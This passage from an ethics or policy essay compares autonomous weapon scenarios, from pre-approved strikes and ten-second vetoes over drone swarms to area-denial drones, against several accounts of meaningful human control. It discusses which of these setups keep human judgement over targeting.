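| A named building, approved before launch | Passes if the facts are right and still hold at impact | Passes if the approver was properly informed | Passes, with little left to the machine | Passes | Passes |
| One class of warship in a bounded sea area for six hours | Passes if the software reliably recognises that class | Borderline, like the naval mine | Passes | Passes if users can foresee what it will attack | Passes if a ship counts as an object |
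| A still image, approved over a slow link | Depends on whether the approver would refuse an unlawful target | Passes only with enough time and information | Passes, but gives up speed | Fails if the approver simply defers | Passes only if the approver really considers any people targeted |
| A locked vehicle after the link drops | Passes at the lock, but misses later changes | Passes while the tracker follows the same vehicle | Passes | Passes if the operator knows the tracker's limits | Passes |
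| A ten-second veto over twenty drones | The veto fails, though earlier limits might pass | Fails unless people made the decisions beforehand | Depends on the commander's limits | Depends on the earlier limits | Fails if the drones select people |
| Anything found in a field | Fails if the drones can't respond to a medic or a surrender | Fails if the drones choose whom to attack | Unclear, because the order doesn't say whom to spare | May pass as control and still be unlawful | Fails |

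The accounts differ on the school in Minab, even though a named building seems like an easy case. Tracking failed because the approval didn't respond to the fact that the building had become a school. Van Diggelen and colleagues could say that control failed because the officers lacked the information they needed to decide. Wood would more likely say that people had control and used it badly. Both explanations trace the error to the same outdated record.

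Whether human approval is more meaningful in the warship case or the still-image case depends on what a person is supposed to control. The still-image case better fits Asaro's near-time decision, since somebody approves that particular attack. Carey and Wood could prefer the warship case, because a commander has had time to choose a class of target that software can recognise and an area where mistakes are unlikely. Ramos's concession about the open ocean also supports the warship case. But a sea that was empty at launch may not stay empty for the six hours, since a ferry travelling at 20 knots can cross an area 40 kilometres wide in about 65 minutes. The warship case then depends heavily on whether the software can tell a ferry from a warship.

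If a cyclist appears beside the locked vehicle in the seconds after the link drops, the drone can't respond to the operator's wish to spare the cyclist. The operator kept control if control means making a choice, but lost it when the link dropped if control means responding to changes.

The ten-second veto does badly on every account that gives weight to the supervisor's ability. If all twenty drones report a target at once, the supervisor has half a second for each. At 15 seconds per judgement, the veto period ends before the supervisor has finished the first. *Warfare* (2026) describes the difference between supervised and fully autonomous weapons as generally one of degree, because people monitor and react so much more slowly than machines. In this case there is nearly no difference. A single command that stops all twenty drones could still be useful if news of a ceasefire arrives, but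 it wouldn't help the supervisor identify a drone that had mistaken a bus for a truck.

If the drones in the field attack everything that moves, people have chosen the place and the machines select very little, much as in an artillery barrage. Software that distinguishes soldiers from farmers would endanger fewer civilians, but the drones would then select people more directly. Someone who objects only to machine selection would therefore have to object more to the second weapon. The tracking condition avoids this strange result, because the second weapon responds to at least one fact that matters, whether someone is a soldier. That weapon still fails the condition if it attacks a soldier who has put up his hands.
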